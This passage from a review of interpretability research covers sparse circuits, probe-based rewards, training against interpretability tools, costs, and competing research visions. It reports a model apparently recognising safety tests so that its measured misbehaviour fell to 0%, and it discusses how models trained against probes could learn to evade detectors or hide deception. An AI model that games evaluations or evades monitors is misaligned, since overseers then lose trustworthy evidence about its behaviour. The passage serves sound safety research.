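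The replication may also have made the problem worse by setting switched-off nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. The author later thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, but with it even the pronoun task would have needed a circuit of about 100 nodes.

Normalisation also contributed to the problem. Removing nodes tends to shorten the final activation vector, and LayerNorm then scales it up more than it would in the complete model. A few nodes that originally had little influence can therefore determine the answer. Fixing the scaling at its original value made the circuits much larger. With this change, the circuits handled sentences with matching genders better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

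Causal scrubbing is a stricter test of an explanation. If the explanation treats two values of a node as equivalent, exchanging them should not affect performance. If it treats a node as irrelevant, replacing its activation with one from random training text should not affect performance either. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits don't fully meet this standard. Many of their nodes carry information in how strongly they activate, so two "on" values are not always interchangeable. They also found that the circuits tolerated random replacement of nodes the explanation treats as irrelevant much less well than mean ablation.

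Another proposal is to ablate random or deliberately difficult subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, instead of always removing all of them. In the cancellation example, some tests would leave B switched on and the circuit would stop working, which would show that B is relevant. An adversary choosing the subsets needs limits, because otherwise it could exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit. One suggested limit is to make it use the same subset for a whole batch of inputs.

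The replication's author recommends choosing a measure of faithfulness first, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and only then checking whether sparse models have smaller circuits. This is sensible because searching for the smallest circuit with a low loss rewards the shortcuts the replication found.

The method used to compare circuits can also change the result. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in a dense model's circuits with the top ten in those of a model with 75% of its weights at zero. The average overlap was 0.67, roughly what two lists sharing eight heads would give. But many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by the heads' order in the model. When Sheng and Fu broke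 ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03.

Overlap between groups of connections was 0.16, about the same as a random baseline. This doesn't prove that the models used different methods, since different components can do the same job in separately trained models. Sheng and Fu ask researchers to state the rules they used to extract and compare circuits, including how they broke ties, and to report a random baseline.

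### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can test sparse training without pruning by studying individual weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short rule could describe when a weight matters across text like the model's training data, not just on one task.

They set one weight to zero, found the words where the model's predictions changed most, and showed these passages to a language model. It proposed up to 100 rules in the form of short programs, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test a rule f, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and calculated

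recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀)/(L_∅ − L₀)

Here L₀ is the original model's loss, L_∅ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L_f is the loss with the weight restored only where the rule applies. They then restored the weight only where the rule does not apply and called the result the "inverse". A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0.

Suppose the original loss is 2.3000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.3040. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.3004, a recovery of 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else instead gives 2.3036, an inverse of 0.1. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, which is 0.9, and the pass mark is 0.75. The rule must also apply to no more than half of all positions in the text, because a rule that always applied would recover the full increase in loss without explaining anything.

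Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested non-zero weights from four models, including a sparse and a dense model from the Anthropic Fellows replication. They scored each rule on text that the language model had not seen when it wrote the rule. The last column counts only the weights whose rules passed reliably across ten further samples.

| Model | Passed on new text | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
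| Replication's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Replication's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, but its strictest test supports only 15.0% and 9.6%. The gap between sparse and dense models is still large, and it does not depend on the faulty pruning. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed reliably. Dense models had very few weights with so much individual influence.

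Some of the rules are more informative than a neuron's label. One neuron in OpenAI's sparse model responds to numbers, and its nine non-zero input weights have their own rules, several of them for numbers with one, two or three digits. Most rules in the study concern a single word or its neighbours, and none depends on tracking something across a passage, such as whether a string is still open. The test may therefore miss weights with more complex roles. It also doesn't show what a weight contributes when it matters.

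Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that most of a sparse model's parameters have explanations if one counts the zeros, which do nothing. This is true but not very informative. If 99% of the weights are zero, 99% already count as explained, while most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable explanation.

### Getting sparse structure from an ordinary model

Researchers may not need to train a sparse model from scratch. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each weight matrix W of a finished model with two sparse matrices:

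W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit with few connections. For example, a unit might compute 2x₁ − x₃ from its inputs and add half of the result to one output. Researchers can rank these units by importance for a task and switch them off, as they would nodes in a sparse model.

Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and neuron-block matrices in GPT-2 Small with sparse ones, then fine-tuned the non-zero values. The resulting model's loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained to be sparse from the start with about the same number of non-zero weights. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens rather than the 2.88 billion used for sparse training, though GPT-2's original training had already used a lot of compute.

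The two models' circuits were broadly similar in size on two of four tasks. On the other two, ablating the sparsely trained model's circuits did not make its answers worse, while the converted model's circuits remained effective. But only about 68% of the weights in these models were zero, so the comparison doesn't cover the extreme sparsity that Gao and colleagues used. Yan and colleagues also tested their circuits with mean ablation, so the doubts about faithfulness apply to these circuits too.

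Sparse weights don't always make a model's computation simpler. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular, but not its computation.

Ordinary networks may also be easier to interpret than advocates of sparse training assume. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as the features of a sparse autoencoder. If this result holds up, researchers could trace many circuits in the neurons of ordinary models, without sparse training or a sparse autoencoder.

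## Using discovered structure to guide further training

Researchers can also combine imposing structure with discovering it. They let a model train normally, then either train it further to make its internals easier to read or use structure they have found in it to influence what it learns next. Neither approach requires training a readable model from scratch.

### Sparsifying attention after pretraining

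Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, train a finished transformer to use fewer attention connections. The softmax in ordinary attention gives every available token some weight, however small, so a little information can flow from each. Draye and colleagues add a gate to every connection that is either open or closed. The chance that token i can read from token j is

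P(open) = σ(qᵢ·kⱼ)

where q is the query, k is the key and σ is the logistic function. For example, suppose a token gives three earlier tokens weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and only the first gate is open. The weights become 0.90, 0 and 0, so nothing from the other two tokens gets through.

Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a chosen limit. The pressure to close gates increases while the loss is under this limit, and accurate prediction gets more weight when the loss exceeds it.

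Draye and colleagues set the loss limit at 3.50 for GPT-2, whose original loss was 3.48, and at 2.29 for OLMo-7B, whose original loss was 2.25. Both models finished within 0.01 of their limits, using 0.22% and 0.44% of their attention connections. An increase of 0.04 means OLMo gives the correct tokens about 4% less probability on average, although the researchers describe this as keeping the original loss. OLMo largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks. The training texts were short, at 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo, so these results don't show how the method affects long documents.

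The researchers then looked for the smallest circuits that preserved 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. To copy a letter from a repeated string, GPT-2 needed 61 attention heads before the extra training and 9 after it. Across all the tasks, the circuits found after the extra training had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections than those found before it.

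The drop in connections was partly guaranteed, because training had already closed more than 99% of them. The drop in heads is smaller but more informative. The researchers tried both zero and mean ablation on each model and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit. Favouring small circuits can produce misleading ones, as the replication of OpenAI's weight-sparse models showed.

Sparse attention also helps fill a gap in Anthropic's attribution graphs, which don't show why a model attended to one word rather than another. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparsified GPT-2 carried 80% of the influence from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Because there were so few open connections to check, computing each graph took several minutes instead of several hours.

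All these explanations describe the retrained model. They would help an auditor only if the developer deployed that version, because the original still spreads the same work over many more heads.

### Bridges between a sparse model and a dense one

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to explain an existing dense model without replacing it. They trained a weight-sparse model alongside it and connected the two with "bridges" before every attention layer and every block of neurons. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse.

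Training penalises translation errors and also runs hybrids of the two models. A hybrid starts processing a text in one model, translates the activations at a single point, and finishes in the other. Its predictions must match the dense model's. This is harder than translating accurately, because the sparse model's remaining layers must be able to continue the computation the dense model began.

The main evidence that the bridges work comes from two edits to a four-layer dense model. In the first, the researchers found a channel in the sparse model that distinguishes double quotation marks from single ones. They gave the models a string that opened with a double mark, changed the channel to its value for a single mark, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In the second,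 they edited a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. This made the dense model more likely to write a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

These edits show that a feature found in the sparse model can have the expected effect in the dense one, but the dense model may not follow the same steps. Two networks could represent the type of quotation mark in matching ways and compute it differently. The 16-fold reduction in circuit size came from sparse models trained from scratch, not bridged ones.

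Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. Using a bridge still requires training a sparse model, which takes a lot of compute. To reduce this compute, they suggest training the sparse model only on a narrow but important range of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusals.

### Learning arithmetic without the pirate style

Goodfire wants to use what researchers discover inside a model to control what the model learns from each example, an approach it calls "intentional design". Its February 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, illustrates the idea with texts that solve simple arithmetic problems in the style of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. Ordinary training gives researchers no way to teach the model the arithmetic from these texts without the pirate style.

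To see which lessons a text contains, Goodfire combines the gradient with a sparse autoencoder. For each dictionary entry, it calculates

average over tokens of zᵢ(dᵢ·g)

Here zᵢ is how strongly the entry is active, dᵢ is its direction, and g is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at that token, so moving the activations along g lowers the loss. An arithmetic entry that is active at 2 with dᵢ·g = 0.4 scores 0.8, and a pirate entry that is active at 3 with dᵢ·g = 0.2 scores 0.6. Both scores are positive, so training on this text would strengthen both entries.

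The text in Goodfire's own example also strengthened entries that few people would think to look for, namely those for encouraging language and for transitional phrases beginning with "So".

A developer could then read the labels and choose which changes to keep. Goodfire's long-term aim is for a language model to make this choice for every training example, using a written set of principles. The essay gives no results for the pirate example.

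The plan depends heavily on the dictionary. If an unwanted lesson has no entry, or has one with a misleading label, nobody will know to remove it. Goodfire adds that the meaning of a model's components can drift during training, so a dictionary that was accurate at the start may become outdated.

### Why deleting part of the gradient fails

The obvious way to refuse the pirate lesson is to delete the pirate direction from every update. Goodfire says that this eventually fails because the model finds another way to express the concept. A small example shows why. Suppose the strength of a model's pirate style is a + b, where a is its activation along the known pirate direction and b is its activation along another direction that affects the output in the same way. The training texts call for a strength of 1, so the loss is

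(1 − a − b)²

Both activations start at 0, and ordinary training raises each to 0.5. If the developer blocks every change to a, b rises to 1 instead. The model talks like a pirate just as much as it would after ordinary training, but a, the activation the developer was watching, stays at 0.

Deleting one direction doesn't change the fact that the texts still reward pirate style. Goodfire's principle of not fighting gradient descent means removing the reason to learn the unwanted lesson. One method it draws on, preventative steering, does this by adding the unwanted direction to the activations during training. In the example, the developer adds 1 to a. The strength is then 1 without any learning and the loss is 0, so training changes neither a nor b. When training ends, the developer removes the added 1, which also removes the pirate style. A real model would be less tidy, because the added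 direction might also affect the arithmetic.

Concept-ablation fine-tuning takes the opposite approach and removes the direction from the activations while the model trains. This would fail with the pirate texts, since b would again rise to 1. It suits cases where the model can fit the data in another way that the developer prefers. For example, models trained on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, sometimes begin to behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Let a now stand for general malice and b for the habit of writing insecure code. With a removed, b rises to 1, which fits the data completely without general malice.

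In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argues that an intervention has to be very robust if breaking it is the only way for the model to do well on a task. If the model has another way to do well, the intervention only has to outweigh the model's tendency toward the unwanted solution. Nanda writes that concept-ablation fine-tuning, which he has worked on, "seems to somewhat work".

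A developer can also change the data before training starts. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) describes a way to predict which behaviours a dataset of preferred answers will strengthen or suppress, and to trace each behaviour to the examples responsible. For the pirate texts, the simplest solution would be to rewrite the sums in plain English.

### Rewarding a model through a probe

Goodfire's first published test of intentional design was on hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Checking the claims in a long answer requires an expert or a model with web search, which is too slow and expensive to repeat throughout training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes on Gemma-3-12B-IT instead.

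Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the claims in a sample of Gemma's answers, and the researchers then trained probes to predict its verdicts from Gemma's activations. One probe finds factual claims and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning makes responses with high grades more likely.

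The reward for a correction is the probe's grade multiplied by two scores, one for being legible and one for being on topic. A correction with a grade of 0.8 and a score of 1 on both has a reward of 0.8. If the legibility score is 0, the reward is 0, whatever the grade.

During training, the grading probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new text. The model in training therefore can't earn a higher reward by rearranging its own activations unless it also writes different words.

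The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of this came from Gemma making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The last 13 came from fixing or retracting the flagged claims. In this test, Gemma wrote 32 possible responses to each flagged claim, and the probes helped choose among them.

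Much of the benefit didn't require reinforcement learning. The original Gemma achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitor and its own corrections inserted. The probes also chose between responses better than Gemma did when it graded them in writing, with a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher at 256 responses per claim. Gemma's activations evidently contain information about a correction's quality that the model doesn't use when asked to judge it.

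Using the probes to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

Prasad and colleagues checked whether the model had simply become less informative. It averaged 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. Most standard benchmark scores barely changed, but the score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2, so Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* announcement slightly overstates the result when it reports no degradation.

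The evaluation is weaker because Gemini both supplied the probe labels and judged the final answers. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, the training could have encouraged such claims without affecting the measured result. The researchers audited Gemini's labels by hand, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

### Training against the tool used for checking

Many safety researchers object to any training of this kind because they want to keep interpretability as an independent check on finished models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique". Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's classic version of the objection: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Training rewards a model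 equally for misbehaving less and for misbehaving in ways the detector misses, so the absence of detections becomes weak evidence that the model is behaving well.

The forum post *Goodfire and training on interpretability* applies the objection to intentional design. Its author recognises that choosing which parts of a gradient to apply differs from penalising whatever a detector finds, but doesn't know whether that difference is enough to protect the detector.

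Goodfire accepts that the simplest form of such training has this problem. If a developer uses a probe on a model's activations to penalise unwanted behaviour, and lets the gradient flow back through that probe, the model learns to produce activations that the probe doesn't flag while the behaviour continues.

The hallucination experiment came out better. After training, Prasad and colleagues ran the grading probes on the new model's activations, and the probes chose corrections as well as they had on the original model's. Evidently, training changed the model's answers more easily than it made the probes unreliable. The comparison used a single 360-step training run, and the researchers accept that further training might change the result.

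Goodfire attributes this to the frozen copy, which kept the gradient from flowing through the probes to the model being trained. The incentives probably helped too, since nothing in the reward favoured a false claim over a retraction. Deception is likely to be harder, because a model would usually deceive to gain something, and a penalty for detected deception doesn't remove that gain. The hallucination result is therefore weak evidence about whether training against a lie detector would be safe.

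Byrnes accepts the objection for straightforward training of language models, but thinks a different design might avoid the problem. He compares the brain to a system that stores beliefs and desires separately. A person can feel rewarded by the belief that a distant friend is happy, and the reward changes what the person wants without directly rewriting the belief. An AI system built this way would not be under direct pressure to corrupt the beliefs that its detector reads. He later added that such a system could still come to repeat a deception that escaped the detector by chance. A model trained against a frozen probe could do the same, since reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high reward.

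Nanda doubts that a sharp line separates forbidden from acceptable training. All training optimises an imperfect measure of good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow measures based on a model's answers but rule out those based on its internals. He worries most about repeatedly retraining a probe while the model trains, because this could teach the model to represent a concept in a form that no probe can easily read. If the probe is frozen, he expects that researchers could probably train a new one afterwards. A commenter on his essay guesses that a model trained this way with reinforcement learning would instead learn to avoid triggering probes in general.

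### Separate tools for training and checking

Goodfire responds to the objection by proposing to train with one set of interpretability tools and check the model with another. Tools used during training run on every example, so they must take little compute, and Goodfire suggests sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A developer needs to check a model thoroughly only once before release, so it can use slower methods, such as activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and AI agents that spend a long time investigating a model.

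This would work if the tools failed independently. But Goodfire concedes the tools may share assumptions, for instance about superposition, which limits how different they can be. If training changed how a model represents deception so that a dictionary no longer captured it, an activation oracle might miss it too. Goodfire is more hopeful about the oracles because they can recognise more complicated patterns than a dictionary. Nanda says he doesn't know whether training against a probe would break the oracles.

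The hallucination experiment is a partial test. The probe that flags false claims played no part in the reward for corrections, and it still worked on the trained model. It caught 61% of the hallucinations in answers without inserted corrections, and 88% of its flags were right. But this is a weak test of independence, because the grading probes are the same kind of tool and Gemini provided the labels for all of them.

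A stronger test would start with a model that has a known hidden objective. Researchers would train one copy against the first tool and give another copy similar training without it. They would check whether the second tool still found the objective in each copy. They would also need another way to tell whether the objective had survived, because if training had removed it, the second tool should find nothing.

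Nanda says interpretability is not yet a proven check. He doesn't trust any existing lie detector, and he regards the use of interpretability in Anthropic's pre-release reports as experimental. On this view, developers who train on interpretability today would not be giving up a dependable safeguard, though they might make it harder to build one.

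## What each route costs and who would pay for it

Interpretability methods reduce accuracy and require compute, labels and researchers' time, all of which are hard to compare. For imposed structure, a useful common measure is how much more compute a developer would need to train a constrained model that is as good as an ordinary one.

### Turning a loss gap into compute

Part of a language model's loss would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is the reducible loss, which falls as the training compute C grows:

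reducible loss = k × C^(−a)

Here k is a constant, and a measures how much extra compute helps. Suppose a constraint makes the reducible loss r times higher at every level of compute. To catch up with the ordinary model, the developer has to multiply the compute by M, where

r × k × (M × C)^(−a) = k × C^(−a)

Cancelling k and C leaves r = M^a, so

M = r^(1/a)

For example, suppose the ordinary model's reducible loss is 0.50, the constraint adds 0.05, and a is 0.15. Then r is 0.55/0.50, or 1.1, and M is about 1.9, so a 10% gap in reducible loss nearly doubles the training compute. These numbers are illustrative, and M depends heavily on a. With the same gap, M is 6.7 if a is 0.05 and 1.4 if a is 0.30.

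A "fixed" penalty can also be either a constant percentage or a constant amount. If a constraint always raises the reducible loss by 10%, M stays at 1.9 however large the model becomes. If it instead adds 0.05 that no amount of compute removes, the developer has to push the reducible loss 0.05 below the ordinary model's to compensate. This takes 2.0 times the compute when the ordinary model's reducible loss is 0.50, 4.4 times when it is 0.25, and about 100 times when it is 0.10. When it is 0.05, compensating becomes impossible. Madsen and colleagues describe the penalty from their concept layer as a small, fixed offset, but a frontier developer would need to know whether it is a constant percentage or a constant amount.

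### The costs reported so far

Few studies of imposed structure report how much extra compute it requires. The table gives the best available figure for each method and the scale at which researchers compared it with an ordinary model.

| Method | Reported cost | Scale of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of named concepts | Unknown at full size | Up to about 1/250 of Steerling-8B's compute |
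| Sparse weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Up to tens of millions of non-zero weights |
| Selective gradient masking | About 1.05 times the compute | 254 million parameters |
| Removable modules (GRAM) | About 1.06 times the compute | 26 million parameters |
| SoLU with LayerNorm | Like changing the model's size by at most 5% | Up to 50 billion parameters |
| Sparse attention, added after training | Loss higher by 0.04 | 7 billion parameters |
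| Concept bottleneck for bird species | 2 to 7 percentage points of accuracy | 11,788 photographs |

Nobody has measured how the last two penalties change with compute, so any conversion to compute is a guess. With the illustrative values above, the 0.04 increase in loss from sparse attention would take about 1.7 times the compute to offset. But the model largely kept its benchmark scores, so the increase in loss may overstate what users would notice.

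Steerling-8B shows how much converting a loss gap into extra compute depends on the assumptions. It has no matched ordinary model, so the gap is unknown. The irreducible loss, which more compute can't remove, is also uncertain. Madsen and colleagues estimate it at 2.66 for ordinary diffusion models, with an interval from 1.95 to 2.84, and Steerling's own loss is 2.72. Suppose an ordinary version would have reached 2.67 and the exponent a is still 0.15. Steerling would then need about 1.6 times the compute to catch up if the irreducible loss is 1.95, and more than 100,000 times if it is 2.66, which is too wide a range for a developer to plan around.

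Training a matched, ordinary version of Steerling would show how large the gap is. Steerling's pretraining took about 21 days on 320 A100 GPUs, or 161,000 GPU-hours, and the ordinary version would take roughly as long.

### Labels and repeated runs

Labelling took about 2% as much compute as training Steerling. Guide Labs ran an annotator with about 0.6 billion parameters over 1.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations at roughly two operations per parameter per token. People could not have done this labelling, which would have taken them about 15,000 working years at ten seconds for each of the 11 billion chunks of text.

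Guide Labs put human effort into designing the process instead. It wrote separate tagging schemes for prose, mathematics and code, then compared several open models as taggers. Some repeated themselves endlessly or produced output that software couldn't parse. With 44 million chunks to tag, badly formatted answers just 1% of the time would have spoiled 440,000 of them. Guide Labs chose a 24-billion-parameter model, the smallest that was reliable enough.

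A larger concept library would need more parameters. Madsen and colleagues calculate that the current library would take up less than 1% of a frontier model, but they hope to reach millions of concepts. Each named concept needs a detector and a direction, each with 4,096 numbers at Steerling's width, so a million named concepts would add 8.2 billion parameters, about as many as Steerling has now. Guide Labs already compresses its unnamed concepts, and compressing the named ones would reduce the number of parameters added.

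Mistakes in a constrained model are expensive because fixing them may require more training. Guide Labs noticed several of Steerling's problems during pretraining, but it expected some to go away on their own and let the run finish. It then did mid-training, partly to repair the damage, with an eighth as many tokens as pretraining.

Not all of this was due to making the model interpretable. Other developers also add a final phase of training on better data, and any model can be trained on too little mathematics. But the overlapping concepts and the poor response to steering did come from the concept design. Once Guide Labs knew what to repair, training the model to respond to steering took four passes over about 400 million tokens, only about 1% of the extra run. In a trial, this training left benchmark scores almost unchanged.

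### The cost of looking afterwards

A failed dictionary does no harm to the model it was meant to explain, so researchers can throw it away and try again. But they have to train new dictionaries for each new model, and perhaps after each round of further training. Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries took only half a day each to train, but dictionaries, like concept libraries, need more weights as they gain entries. A dictionary with a million entries for a layer of 4,096 neurons has 8.2 billion weights and covers only that layer.

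Reading the entries takes longer still. At one minute each, one person would need 100 working years to read the roughly 12 million active entries in Anthropic's largest dictionary. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, so the job would take all of them about two to three years. Researchers therefore leave most labelling to language models and accept that some labels will be wrong.

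Research can also go in an unproductive direction for a long time. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind recount that their team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For months they worked on reconstructing activations more accurately, without knowing how accurate a reconstruction had to be for any practical purpose. They think they would have progressed much faster if they had tested the tool on useful tasks from the start.

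The largest risk of discovery is that nobody finds a dangerous feature. This is hard to plan for because an audit that misses a hidden objective produces the same clean report as an audit of a safe model. A developer bears the whole loss when a constraint makes its model weaker, while its users and the public would bear much of the harm from a missed deception. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to prefer a cheap search to a constraint that weakens its model, even where the constraint would be better overall.

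### Who would accept a weaker model?

Competition makes frontier developers the least likely to pay for a method that handicaps their models. Amodei, who runs one of these companies, says of AI progress, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." If that is right, a company that accepts a large handicap mostly just falls behind its competitors. Suppose a developer's training compute quadruples every year. A method that needs 1.9 times the compute would put it five or six months behind, which some developers might tolerate for a large gain in safety. The extra compute needed for sparse weights would put it three to five years behind.

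Developers' public accounts of their own practice fit this. The uses they describe are mostly cheap and applied after training. Google and Anthropic screen requests with probes, and Anthropic has also used dictionaries and steering to examine models before release. By contrast, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI don't expect their sparse method to reach frontier models, and Anthropic said that it had not put GRAM into production. These accounts don't cover everything companies do internally, and companies may have reasons not to describe their training methods.

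Developers have adopted one kind of imposed structure, mixtures of experts, on a large scale because it saves compute. Somewhat more readable neurons are a side benefit. Developers don't need a safety reason to adopt a constraint that makes training cheaper, so lowering the cost of readable designs may increase their adoption more than making them more readable would.

The tradeoff is different for regulated industries. A hospital that wants to grade arthritis needs a model that is good at one task, and its doctors can name the relevant concepts. A bank or hospital might reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy for a model that people can correct, and on knee X-rays the concept bottleneck model lost no accuracy. But it should first check for leakage. The failed attempt to correct Steerling's answers in urgent medical cases also suggests that it shouldn't buy a model for its labels alone.

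Researchers can accept the highest costs, because they can learn from a model that nobody would want to use. Gao and colleagues think that fully understanding a sparse model as capable as GPT-3 could greatly help develop a general theory of cognition. If sparse models still needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as equally capable dense ones, matching a dense model trained on Steerling's budget would take 16 to 161 million GPU-hours.

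### Full understanding or useful tools?

Leo Gao, the lead author of that study, argues for aiming at full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay from December 2025. Gao compares testing a model's behaviour to debugging a program with print statements. Each test yields only "a few bits of information", and several explanations may still fit. A debugger shows the program's actual state, and programmers who start using one often find that many of their assumptions were wrong. Similarly, someone who understood a model's mechanisms could tell whether it was scheming when its behaviour alone didn't show this.

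Gao's other main reason is that future AI will probably differ from today's models. Developers can't tell when a safety method will stop working if they don't know why it works, and understanding it might at least give them some warning. The essay therefore proposes starting with a fully interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, and using what researchers learn from it to build an interpretable GPT-2.

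As evidence of progress, Gao points to a circuit found in 2022 that contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the neuron blocks. The sparse models' circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao concedes that the comparison is awkward, because the new circuits come from models trained to be readable. Gao also writes that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strictest measures of understanding. Gao sees this as room for improvement, but it also means that nobody yet knows whether the strictest standard is achievable.

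Nanda and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about where most additional effort should go. They were disappointed by progress towards complete reverse engineering, including their own. Dictionaries still leave large errors, and ablations are hard to interpret because networks can compensate when researchers remove a part. They also see "no signs" that inherently interpretable methods will become cheap enough for frontier models. This is fair for sparse weights but too sweeping for imposed structure in general, because selective gradient masking had a low cost, though only in a small model.

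Nanda and colleagues recommend choosing a goal that matters for safety, then finding a "proxy task", a problem on today's models that gives measurable feedback on progress towards that goal. They advise trying the simplest methods first. Researchers can follow their curiosity, but should stop after a set period (the team aims for two weeks) and check whether what they found helps with a real task. The team wants results within about ten years, and particularly values work that would be useful within two to five, in case very capable AI arrives soon.

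Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model recognised the tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt describing a test and one describing a real user, and subtracted that direction as the model ran. The measured rate rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, stresses how crude this method was, and says that sparse autoencoders generally do worse than "dumb things like steering vectors and linear probes" when researchers already know what they are looking for. Nanda, who calls himself "a big convert to probes" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, still considers sparse autoencoders good for generating unexpected hypotheses.

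The example supports using simple tools, but it also illustrates Gao's worry. The edit might have caused some of the misbehaviour instead of revealing it, and Nanda and colleagues say ruling out such side effects is a central difficulty. Doing so requires a better understanding of what the edit did.

One critic of Gao's essay argues that people can't fully understand a capable model, because it contains more detail about the world than anyone can hold in mind. Even answering a single question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The critic adds that if Gao would settle for explanations that are merely more reliable, the ambitious programme starts to look like the pragmatic one. Another respondent defends Gao, arguing that pragmatic tools will only work for a limited time, because training on their signals encourages models to evade them. Full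 understanding might show what had gone wrong, so that researchers could fix it at the source.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 essay, argues that a field can't judge its progress by both understanding and practical results, because "the metric one eats the other". Its example is tools that translate activations into sentences, which don't show which part of an activation produced the explanation and can invent thoughts the model never had. The risk is real, but Nanda and colleagues partly anticipate it. They accept predictions about a model as proxy tasks, so a researcher can score well by predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a deceptive answer. They also warn that optimising too hard for any proxy will produce methods that exploit its quirks.

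Other critics doubt that anyone can choose important science by its expected uses, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their work would be used. Google DeepMind's team replies that basic science without clear milestones feels like "fumbling in the dark". The team doesn't want ambitious research to stop, but calls it one bet among several.

Goodfire thinks developers can have both deep understanding and practical results, and its *On optimism for interpretability* expresses confidence that engineers can build understandable frontier systems. In its plan for intentional design, Goodfire measures interpretability by whether it helps training produce the intended model, and predicts that developers will get much more out of each unit of compute. If that prediction is right, competition would push developers towards interpretability. Probe rewards were cheap in Goodfire's hallucination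 experiment, which lends the prediction some support. But the experiment covered only one behaviour in one fairly small model, and Goodfire says that its current techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviours.
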